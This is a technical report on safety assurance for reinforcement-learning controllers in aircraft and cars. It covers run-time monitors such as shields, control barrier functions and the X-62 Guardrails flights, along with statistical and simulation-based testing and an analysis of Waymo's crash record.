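ASTM International's standard F3269 adapts this design to aircraft. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision widened the scope. The standard surrounds a "complex function", which could be an RL policy, with conventional parts: an input manager that checks sensor data, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch. Developers assure these parts to the level the hazard requires, but can assure the complex function to a lower level. The applicant still has to show that the monitor's limits are right for the particular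 aircraft.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes three types of monitor, which differ in how they intervene. A switching monitor runs a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control to the policy. A latched monitor keeps control for longer, until the system meets specified conditions. A filtering monitor makes small changes to the policy's commands.

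### Shields

RL researchers often use the word "shield" for a monitor that software derives from a model with a finite number of states. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to RL in 2018. The software works backwards from the states to avoid:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Forbid any action that could lead to a marked state, however unlikely that is.
3. Mark any state that has no permitted action left.
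4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

For the can-collecting robot, the unsafe state is a flat battery. Searching on a low battery could run it flat, so the software forbids that action. It does not mark the low-battery state as unsafe, because the robot can still recharge. The finished shield is a single rule against searching on a low battery. With it, the robot earns 2 points a step instead of 2.5, but its battery never runs flat, whatever the policy has learned.

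The guarantee depends only on the list of possible transitions, not on their probabilities. If a worn battery can go from high to flat in one search, the list is wrong and the guarantee fails. Listing every state is also impractical for an aircraft because its position and speed vary continuously.

### Control barrier functions

For continuous systems, engineers define safety by a set of states that the system must never leave. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls a set forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in the set always stays in it. A set of states that meet the safety limits at the current moment may not have this property. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum permitted distance from another but is closing too fast to avoid a collision.

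A control barrier function $h$ is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The barrier certificates described earlier prove that one particular policy is safe. A control barrier function instead determines which commands a monitor may let through, whatever policy they come from. The monitor requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system can't cross.

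For the car and the wall, let $h = d - v^2/2a$, which is the earlier certificate with its sign reversed, and let $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$. The condition then becomes a minimum braking rate:

$$b \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\kappa h}{v}\right)$$

With $v = 20$, $a = 5$ and $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, the monitor requires no braking at 80 metres, 2.5 metres per second squared at 60 metres, and the maximum of 5 at 40 metres. At 60 metres, it raises the policy's command to 2.5 if the policy proposes 1, but leaves a proposed 4 unchanged. When there are several commands and limits, the monitor solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

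The method needs a barrier function that suits the machine. An aeroplane, for example, has to roll before it can turn. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one common type of barrier function made no use of rolling and could fail to keep an aircraft inside a boundary. A more complex function solved this problem. The guarantee also no longer holds if the formula requires a stronger manoeuvre than the machine can perform.

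### Backup manoeuvres and blending

The backup-set method avoids impossible demands by building the safe set from a manoeuvre that the machine can perform. Engineers choose a backup manoeuvre and a small backup set, in which the manoeuvre is known to keep the system safe indefinitely. In operation, software repeatedly predicts what would happen over the next $T$ seconds if the manoeuvre began now. Singletary and colleagues combine the results in one number:

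$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{h_b(\varphi_b(T,x)),\ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h(\varphi_b(\theta,x))\right\}$$

Here $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the manoeuvre, $h$ measures the margin to the nearest limit, and $h_b$ is zero or positive in the backup set. If $h_I$ is zero or positive, the system can escape without breaking any limit. The states with this property form a forward invariant set under the backup controller, because the manoeuvre leads only to other states from which escape is possible.

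The software then mixes the proposed command $u_d$ with the backup command $u_b$:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_d + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The blending parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the proposed command passes unchanged, to 1, where the backup has full control. The designer sets $\beta$ to determine how early the backup begins to act. The backup's share is about 5% when $h_I$ is $3/\beta$, 37% at $1/\beta$ and 100% at the boundary. Blending needs less computation than the optimisation method, which has to calculate how $h_I$ changes with every state variable.

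### The Guardrails flights

Singletary and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, called Guardrails, and tested it in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experimental flight controls. The team completed 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Guardrails supervised a human pilot rather than an RL policy, and the pilot tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

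- **Load factor.** The limits were 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is the load in level flight. When the pilot pulled back hard, the software kept its own command within the limits, but the measured load overshot them by fractions of a g.
- **Altitude.** The pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and $\lambda$ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot never lost all control.
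- **Boundary.** The pilot flew straight at an invisible boundary. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to it, then resisted about 25 seconds of commands to roll towards it.
- **Combined limits.** In one ten-minute test, the pilot challenged the boundary, the floor and the load limits several times. The aircraft respected the boundary and the floor, again with slight load overshoots.

The overshoots came from the model in Guardrails, which treats the response to a load command as a simple lag. A simple lag can't overshoot, but the real control system is more complicated. Singletary and colleagues call the violations minor and suggest adding a margin or using a better model. The model also treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind.

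Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, so a policy could respect every enforced limit and still bring the aircraft close to a stall. The boundary in the published equations is a straight line, and an aircraft that has turned around can fly away from it indefinitely. Inside a closed area, the aircraft would eventually reach another side, so the designers would need a different backup set, such as a continuous circle.

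A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test of a monitor, but an RL policy could fail in other ways. The proof behind the blending method assumes that the proposed command does not jump as the state changes. A policy that chooses between separate commands, such as "turn left" and "turn right", breaks this assumption. There were also only 14 test points. Even if they had been a random sample of future use, they would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor fails in less than about 19% of cases.

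### RL agents in the X-62

Software trained with RL had already flown the X-62 in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers first loaded their agents into the aircraft in early December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) cites a Defense Department total of 21 flights between then and September 2023, when the X-62 flew simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* instead reports that the 21 flights came before the dogfights.

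According to Aerospace America, three companies supplied agents, and Johns Hopkins University supplied another for comparison. One of the companies, Shield AI, describes in *Autonomy for the World* how it trained its agents. They fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents, and fighter pilots helped set the training objectives.

The flights depended for their safety on separate safeguards, not on this training. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, and the ACE team left it unchanged. The team also stopped an engagement if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

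Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the pilots on board never had to use their own switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it does not measure how often the automatic trips activated.

Because the trips were independent of the agents, the team could change the agents quickly. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the programme, and engineers often made changes overnight. Under conventional certification, each change would have needed an impact analysis. Some changes corrected differences between the simulator and the aircraft. Pilots found, for example, that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, so engineers added a limit on closing speed to its training.

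These flights are good evidence that an RL policy can control a fighter within a restricted set of conditions, but they provide little evidence about its failure rate. If each of the 21 flights had lasted two hours, 42 hours without an accident would show only that the accident rate was below about one in 14 hours, at 95% confidence. The trips also rely on a human pilot to take over, and an uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic replacement for that pilot. In April 2024, the head of the Test Pilot School said there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

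Testing has since expanded. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from the operational fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. In August, D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reported 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that test pilots on the X-62 can still disengage the software. Not all AI agents use RL, so these later flights may not add evidence about RL policies.

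### Monitored policies in simulation and the laboratory

Molnar and colleagues used a control barrier function to monitor an RL policy in a detailed X-62 simulation built from flight-test data. The policy had to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. When the researchers put another aircraft in its path, the monitor altered the policy's commands to avoid a collision, even though the barrier function came from a much simpler model of the aircraft. However, the researchers ran only one such scenario, and they kept the aircraft within its other limits, such as angle of attack, by tuning the monitor rather than by proof.

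Tests on real hardware were more difficult. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used quadrotors in a caged laboratory to imitate one spacecraft inspecting another. They trained 20 policies without enforcing any safety limits and chose four for the experiments. The monitor used barrier functions to limit speed and distance.

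With one policy, the monitor intervened frequently to enforce the speed limits. The simulated spacecraft then used less fuel and followed a slightly tighter orbit, but did not inspect every point. When the policy received measured positions instead of simulated ones, noise made its thrust commands fluctuate and the quadrotor drifted towards a wall. A second monitor, which protected the laboratory and used a model of the quadrotor itself, prevented a crash.

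Dunlap and colleagues also tested the spacecraft monitor with a conventional controller they had designed to cause a collision. With simulated positions, the monitor kept the simulated spacecraft at the required distance of 10 metres. With measured positions, the spacecraft crossed this limit before settling near it. The limit equals the combined radii they assumed for the two spacecraft, so crossing it in orbit would mean contact. The researchers expect minor improvements, such as barrier functions that allow for disturbances, to assure safety in all scenarios. That is plausible for small errors, but they have not yet tested it.

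### How failures combine

A simple calculation shows why monitors are attractive. Suppose that a policy gives one unsafe command per thousand hours and that the monitor misses one unsafe command in a million. If the failures are independent, the rate of uncorrected unsafe commands is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

This would meet aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, although neither component comes close to it alone.

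Independence is difficult to achieve, even when designers aim for it. Hobbs and colleagues analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which an RL policy would bring an aircraft into formation behind another. A filtering monitor would prevent collisions and boundary violations, with the aircraft's own safety trips as a second check and a safety pilot as a third. For each signal between these components, the researchers asked what would happen if it was missing, wrong, badly timed or too long.

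The monitor's logic is separate from the policy's, but the policy, the monitor, the safety trips and the pilot all receive the same position reports. Only the pilot can also look out of the window. If a report shows the lead aircraft 300 feet further away than it is, the policy may fly into that aircraft while the monitor and the safety trips allow every command.

Suppose that a shared sensor fault of this kind happens once in ten million hours and always defeats the monitor. The total rate is then

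$$10^{-9} + 10^{-7} = 1.01 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

This is about 100 times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the sensor, so making the monitor a thousand times better would hardly change the total. The table shows how other assumptions affect the original calculation.

| Assumption | Uncorrected unsafe commands per hour |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in a billion |
| Shared sensor fault once in 10 million hours | About 1 in 10 million |
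| Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the situations that the policy gets wrong | 1 in a million |
| Policy gives one unsafe command every hour | 1 in a million |

The third row would apply if the policy and the monitor found the same situations difficult, for example because their developers used the same faulty aircraft model. A miss rate of one in a million is also hard to demonstrate by testing. Supporting it with 95% confidence would take about three million representative unsafe commands without a miss. A proof can replace most of this testing, but only where its model of the aircraft and sensors is accurate.

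Giving the monitor its own sensors would help more than improving the monitor. If the sensors failed independently, each once in ten million hours, and each fault lasted an hour, both would rarely be wrong at the same time. But two satellite navigation receivers would not be independent, because jamming could affect both.

### Objections to relying on a monitor

Some systems have no safe backup. An F-16 in empty airspace can turn round, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. For a policy that doses insulin, both giving too much and withholding it can be dangerous. The backup-set method solves part of this problem by keeping the system in states from which the backup manoeuvre still works. Hobbs and colleagues add that software should check that the system is in such a state before the policy takes control, since an aircraft that starts too close to a boundary may already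 be unable to avoid crossing it. But an engine failure or an unexpected move by another vehicle can still make the backup manoeuvre unworkable afterwards.

The monitor may also estimate the state wrongly, as in the quadrotor experiment. Designers can allow for this by tightening the limits. If position errors can reach 230 metres, they would narrow a 1,000-metre-wide corridor to 540 metres. This protects against errors up to the assumed size, but a sensor fault may produce a larger one.

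Tighter limits lead to more needless interventions. Guardrails began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the pilot and the backup pushed in opposite directions. Stronger blending could reduce the bouncing, but it would take control from the pilot earlier. Needless interventions can also cause accidents. If a monitor intervenes needlessly once every 100 hours, and one such intervention in ten million is catastrophic, these accidents alone use up the allowance of one per billion hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend that designers set acceptable rates for both missed and needless interventions.

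A policy may learn to rely on its monitor if the monitor is active during training. Suppose a policy for the car earns reward for speed and the monitor always brakes in time. The policy never crashes, so training doesn't teach it to brake. It might then give an unsafe command every hour instead of every thousand hours, as in the last row of the table, and a monitor failure would be far more likely to cause an accident.

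Developers can reduce this reliance by penalising the policy whenever the monitor intervenes, or by training without the monitor, as Dunlap and colleagues did. The plan for Have Leash included policies trained with and without a monitor. In either case, a certifier should check how often the policy gives unsafe commands in a simulator with the monitor switched off. That rate can change with every retraining, so each new policy still needs some reassessment, though less than it would without a monitor.

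### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The monitors above check whether a command is safe. Others check whether the policy's inputs differ from those it trained on, because its commands are then less trustworthy. The simplest version compares measurements such as speed, altitude and temperature with the declared operating conditions. This check is easy to verify, but it can miss an unusual combination of individually normal values.

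*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) describes a more flexible safety module for aircraft collision avoidance in conditions that differ from training. It uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through the network many times with a different random set of neurons switched off each time. If 48 out of 50 runs recommend a left turn, the situation is probably similar to those the policy saw in training. If the runs split 27 to 23, the monitor can hand control to a backup. The module also repeats the calculation with slightly altered inputs, a technique called data augmentation.

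Disagreement between runs is useful evidence that an input is unfamiliar, though unfamiliar inputs may be harmless. The runs can also all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove safety. The DLR team's Safety Nets, by contrast, can identify each of a network's known errors exactly because they store those errors on a finite grid.

A detector that wrongly flags one familiar input in a thousand would raise about 36 false alarms an hour in a controller that acts ten times a second. A designer could require five alarms in a row before the monitor acts, but this would delay the response to a real problem by about half a second, during which an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 100 metres.

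The response to an alarm needs as much testing as the detector. In the lunar lander experiments on filtered observations, a detector that replaced suspicious readings with old ones did more harm than the attack. A backup controller can also fail if it depends on the same unfamiliar input, such as a camera image obscured by snow. It should use different sensors where possible, or a manoeuvre that needs little information.

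## Statistical testing in simulation and on public roads

A designer needs about three million trials without a miss to show that a monitor misses fewer than one unsafe command in a million. The same arithmetic determines how much flying or driving is needed to show that a whole aircraft or car meets a claimed failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures looks for the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

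$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With any larger $p$, a clean record would be even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is accurate enough once $n$ exceeds about 30, and it also works when $n$ is measured in hours or miles.

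Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete the test. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that the system stays the same throughout. For example, three billion hours of trials in fine weather would provide very little evidence about how the system performs in icing conditions.

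### Deaths per mile

Fatal road accidents are more common, so the numbers are less hopeless. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* put the US rate for the first half of the year at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, its maker would need

$$\frac{3}{1.02 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 294 \text{ million miles}$$

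without a death. At the rate for the whole of 2025, which TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives as 1.10, the answer is about 273 million.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), which concluded that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The larger figures apply when the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. For example, a car that was really 20% safer than the average driver would need about 14 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing any improvement at 95% confidence.

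Test fleets would have taken tens or hundreds of years to cover such distances, so Kalra and Paddock argued that test driving alone could not show that a car was safe before its release. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016). By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its crash-data web page, *Safety Impact*. A company can therefore now drive the distance at the lower end of the 2016 range, but only with a service that already carries passengers.

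### Whether earlier miles still count

Those 271.3 million miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the data by release would make the results less certain, and it points out that recent releases account for most of the distance. Researchers have long pooled data similarly for conventional safety features, combining results for emergency braking systems from several manufacturers.

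A pooled record is fair evidence of whether the service has been safer than human drivers, but poor evidence of whether the latest release is. Suppose a company's older releases cover 280 million miles without a death and a new one covers another 14 million. If the new release were ten times as deadly as the average human driver, there would still be a 24% chance of no deaths in its 14 million miles, and the pooled record would then pass the 294-million-mile test.

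How much of the earlier test evidence still applies after a change depends on what changed. Correcting the text on a passenger display does not affect the evidence, but after retraining a policy, the developer needs a specific reason to count miles driven with the previous policy. One option is to run both versions through the same simulated situations and study every difference, though this covers only the situations tested.

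A large fleet can quickly rebuild some of the evidence for a new release. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total at more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet was covering roughly 4 million miles a week that spring. Human drivers in the areas where it operates have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. About four weeks without such a crash could therefore show that a single release, used across the fleet, beats this rate. The same test for deaths, using the national rate, would take about 17 months. In both cases the public would be exposed to the new release while the evidence accumulated.

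### Tests of known scenarios

Before release, developers rely heavily on simulation. The simplest method is to list situations that a driver should handle and test many versions of each. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan compare this to a driving test. They cite research finding that more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary skills as well as responses to unusual events.

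*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applied the method. For a car cutting in ahead, the study took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and described each by the distance between the cars and their difference in speed. It graded the possible combinations of the two by how hard the tested car would have to brake, compared with what human drivers do, and sampled the difficult ones more densely. The driving software ran each case three times, and a single collision in any case meant failing the skill.

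The team tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 skills, and it passed six. It collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, but in fewer than 3% of runs with a left turn across oncoming traffic. The tests treat the software as a black box, so testers could apply them unchanged to an RL policy.

The 14 skills cover the crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. This doesn't mean they cover 63.3% of the risk, because a car may handle a cut-in on a dry road and fail on a wet one. The results also don't show how often a car would fail in normal driving, because the researchers deliberately chose more hard cases than a driver would meet.

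### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for that choice. Testers make dangerous events more common than in real traffic and then give each resulting crash less weight. Let $x$ describe everything that the other road users do during a trip, and let $A$ be a crash. If $P(x)$ is the probability of $x$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, the crash rate in normal traffic is

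$$P(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[P(A \mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A \mid x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose that a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in a million and that the test produces it on one trip in 100. Each crash that follows then has a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 test trips there will be about 100 of these cut-ins. If the car crashes in 20 of them, the estimate is

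$$\frac{20 \times 10^{-4}}{10{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

or one crash in five million trips. Ten thousand ordinary trips would probably not have included the cut-in at all. (Researchers use similar weights to judge treatment policies from patient records.)

The formula gives the right answer on average only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every event that could cause a crash. If the test traffic never includes a child running out from behind a bus, the estimate omits every crash of that kind. Each weight is a product of many factors, one for each decision by another driver, so on a long trip a few weights can dominate the estimate.

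### Training the traffic with RL

Feng, Sun and colleagues used RL to choose when surrounding cars should do something dangerous (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). The other cars mostly behave as human drivers do in recorded traffic, and a neural network sets the probability that the most critical one makes a dangerous move at a given moment. Changing so few decisions keeps the importance weights from varying too widely.

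Ordinary RL has trouble learning this task because almost nothing that happens in traffic affects whether a crash occurs. The researchers therefore removed every moment when no crash was close and joined the rest, which is what they mean by "dense". In a simpler task, whose only goal was to cause as many crashes as possible, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The dense version learned to make the tested car crash in that task, while ordinary RL learned nothing useful.

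To measure the speed-up, they counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate $p$ to within 30% at 90% confidence. Direct testing needs about $(1.645/0.3)^2 \approx 30$ crashes for this, or about $30/p$ tests. On a simulated two-lane highway, where the car crashed about 1.6 times in ten million runs, that comes to about 190 million tests.

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
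|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and got matching crash rates, strong evidence that the weighting works. The last two rows come from a real car running Autoware on closed tracks in Michigan. All the surrounding traffic was virtual, but the car received it as if it were real. Nobody drove 25 million test runs in natural traffic for comparison, so the largest speed-ups are calculated rather than measured.

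A small weighted sample can also look more precise than it is. If one rare kind of crash carries a large weight and has not yet occurred, the estimate will be too low and its error range too narrow. When the researchers trained the traffic only on data it had generated itself, the estimated crash rate was also too low, which in a certification test would mean approving an unsafe car. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed, separate policy.

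Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, extended the method to whole trips around a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test track. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware crashed once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. They also found faults that a list of scenarios would probably have missed. On one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path when another car edged in and could get stuck, but only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The researchers reported this to the developers, who corrected it.

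### Checking the simulator

Importance sampling reduces the error from running too few tests, but it does not correct errors in the simulator. If the simulated traffic produces dangerous cut-ins half as often as real traffic, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half the true rate, however many tests the developer runs.

A developer therefore has to compare the simulator with real traffic. Liu and colleagues simulated ordinary human traffic at Mcity and counted 2.93 crashes per million miles. Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021 show a rate of 3.00, a difference of about 2%. The mix of crash types was also close to that in Ann Arbor. Such agreement is more convincing if the developer did not use the records to tune the simulator. The researchers had no real measurements of traffic density, speed or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

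The 2% figure describes simulated people driving among other simulated people. The gap for the tested car could be much larger, for two reasons the researchers discuss. Their simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every object, bypassing its cameras and other sensors, so the crash rate of one per 330 miles excludes perception errors. Human behaviour is also hard to simulate over long periods, and people may treat a driverless car differently from another driver.

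Small errors in a simulator's physics also matter. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 2.7 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a simulator that omits a delay of that length could show a near miss where a real car would hit a pedestrian.

When the team drove a real car running Autoware among virtual traffic at Mcity, its crashes resembled those in the simulation. This is encouraging, but they did not measure a crash rate on the track to compare with the simulated one, and they again bypassed perception. A developer could measure the gap between simulation and track by repeating the same manoeuvres in both and comparing stopping distances and clearances. Rare events will always be the hardest to check, because at three crashes per million miles a simulator has very few real crashes to learn from.

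### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) has a different aim. It does not estimate how often a system fails, but looks for the likeliest way that it could. An RL agent controls the disturbances, such as sensor errors or the movements of other aircraft, and learns to make the tested system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the problem as

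$$\max_{x_0, \ldots, x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability in state $s_t$, and $E$ is the set of failures. The agent's reward has three parts:

- At every step, it receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, so unlikely disturbances cost more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.
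- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses an amount equal to the miss distance, which tells it how close it came.

The probability of a disturbance matters here, unlike in adversarial training, where attackers may use any disturbance within a fixed budget. This is because some failures are always possible and not very informative. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, and no driving policy could prevent the crash.

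Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing while helping to validate prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system, for the FAA. They could not read the software's internal state, so they let the agent choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which also allows engineers to replay any failure exactly. The agent searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The team reported the most likely cases to the ACAS X developers.

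They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and rewards the agent when one fails and the other does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. This method would also suit testing a retrained policy, because it searches directly for situations that the old policy handles and the new one does not.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied AST to commercial software for self-driving trucks. In their main scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. They compared three ways of choosing the errors:

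| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model trained on dangerous errors | 300 | 3.1% |

By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs put the collision rate in this scenario below 0.15%. The 94.6% measures how well the agent learned to cause collisions, not how often they would occur in random runs, and the errors it used were far less likely than those from the diffusion model. AST also tended to find one kind of failure repeatedly. The diffusion model found nine collisions that were more varied and about as likely as ordinary random runs. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

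The probabilities depend on the assumed error distribution. Warner and colleagues chose one meant to be at least as bad as the specification allows, rather than measuring a real sensor. Basic AST also treats the error at each step as independent. Ten large errors in a row, each with a probability of one in 100, would then have a probability of $10^{-20}$, although one frozen sensor could produce all ten. An applicant who uses AST should include such faults as separate disturbances. As with attacks on a policy's inputs, a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

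### RL in cars on public roads

Company papers show that developers of driving systems use RL, but seldom establish that a particular product on the road depends on it. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving, combining imitation with RL that penalised collisions and leaving the road. In the hardest simulated scenarios, it failed 38% less often than a policy trained by imitation alone. But this was a research policy, and Waymo's crash data do not show how the company trained the software in its cars.

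In a 2018 experiment, the British company Wayve used RL on a real car, rewarding it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over, and the car learned to follow a lane. In 2025, Nvidia researchers described Alpamayo-R1, a driving model trained first on examples and then with RL, which they tested in a car on city streets. The Chinese supplier Momenta announced the same year that its next driving model for production cars would be based on RL. This is the most direct statement about RL in a commercial product, but it gives an assessor little to examine.

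### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest public record for driverless cars. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table covers driving up to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from the published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard calculation on those counts that treats the human rate as exact.

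| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 94 | 93% | 85–97% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The more serious question is whether the human baseline is fair, which depends on several choices.

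Crash rates for automated fleets and human drivers are comparable only if both count the same unit. In 2022, American drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it rightly uses the crashed-vehicle rate for human drivers. Using the lower rate would make any fleet look nearly twice as dangerous relative to human drivers.

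Another is underreporting, since federal estimates suggest that the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not adjusted, which probably makes them conservative.

Location affects the human baseline even more. The human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo weights the baseline by where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

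The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that the software drives better than an alert person in a new car. Insurance data address the part of this objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

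Waymo's staff produce the main comparison, but they use federally required crash reports and publish the data for others to check. Earlier versions appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with injuries. A later one covered 56.7 million miles, broke the results down by type of crash, and found the largest reduction at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines crashes from every driverless operator that reports to NHTSA and finds a pattern consistent with this. It compares only the mix of crash types, so it gives no evidence that other companies' cars crash less often than Waymo's or than cars driven by people.

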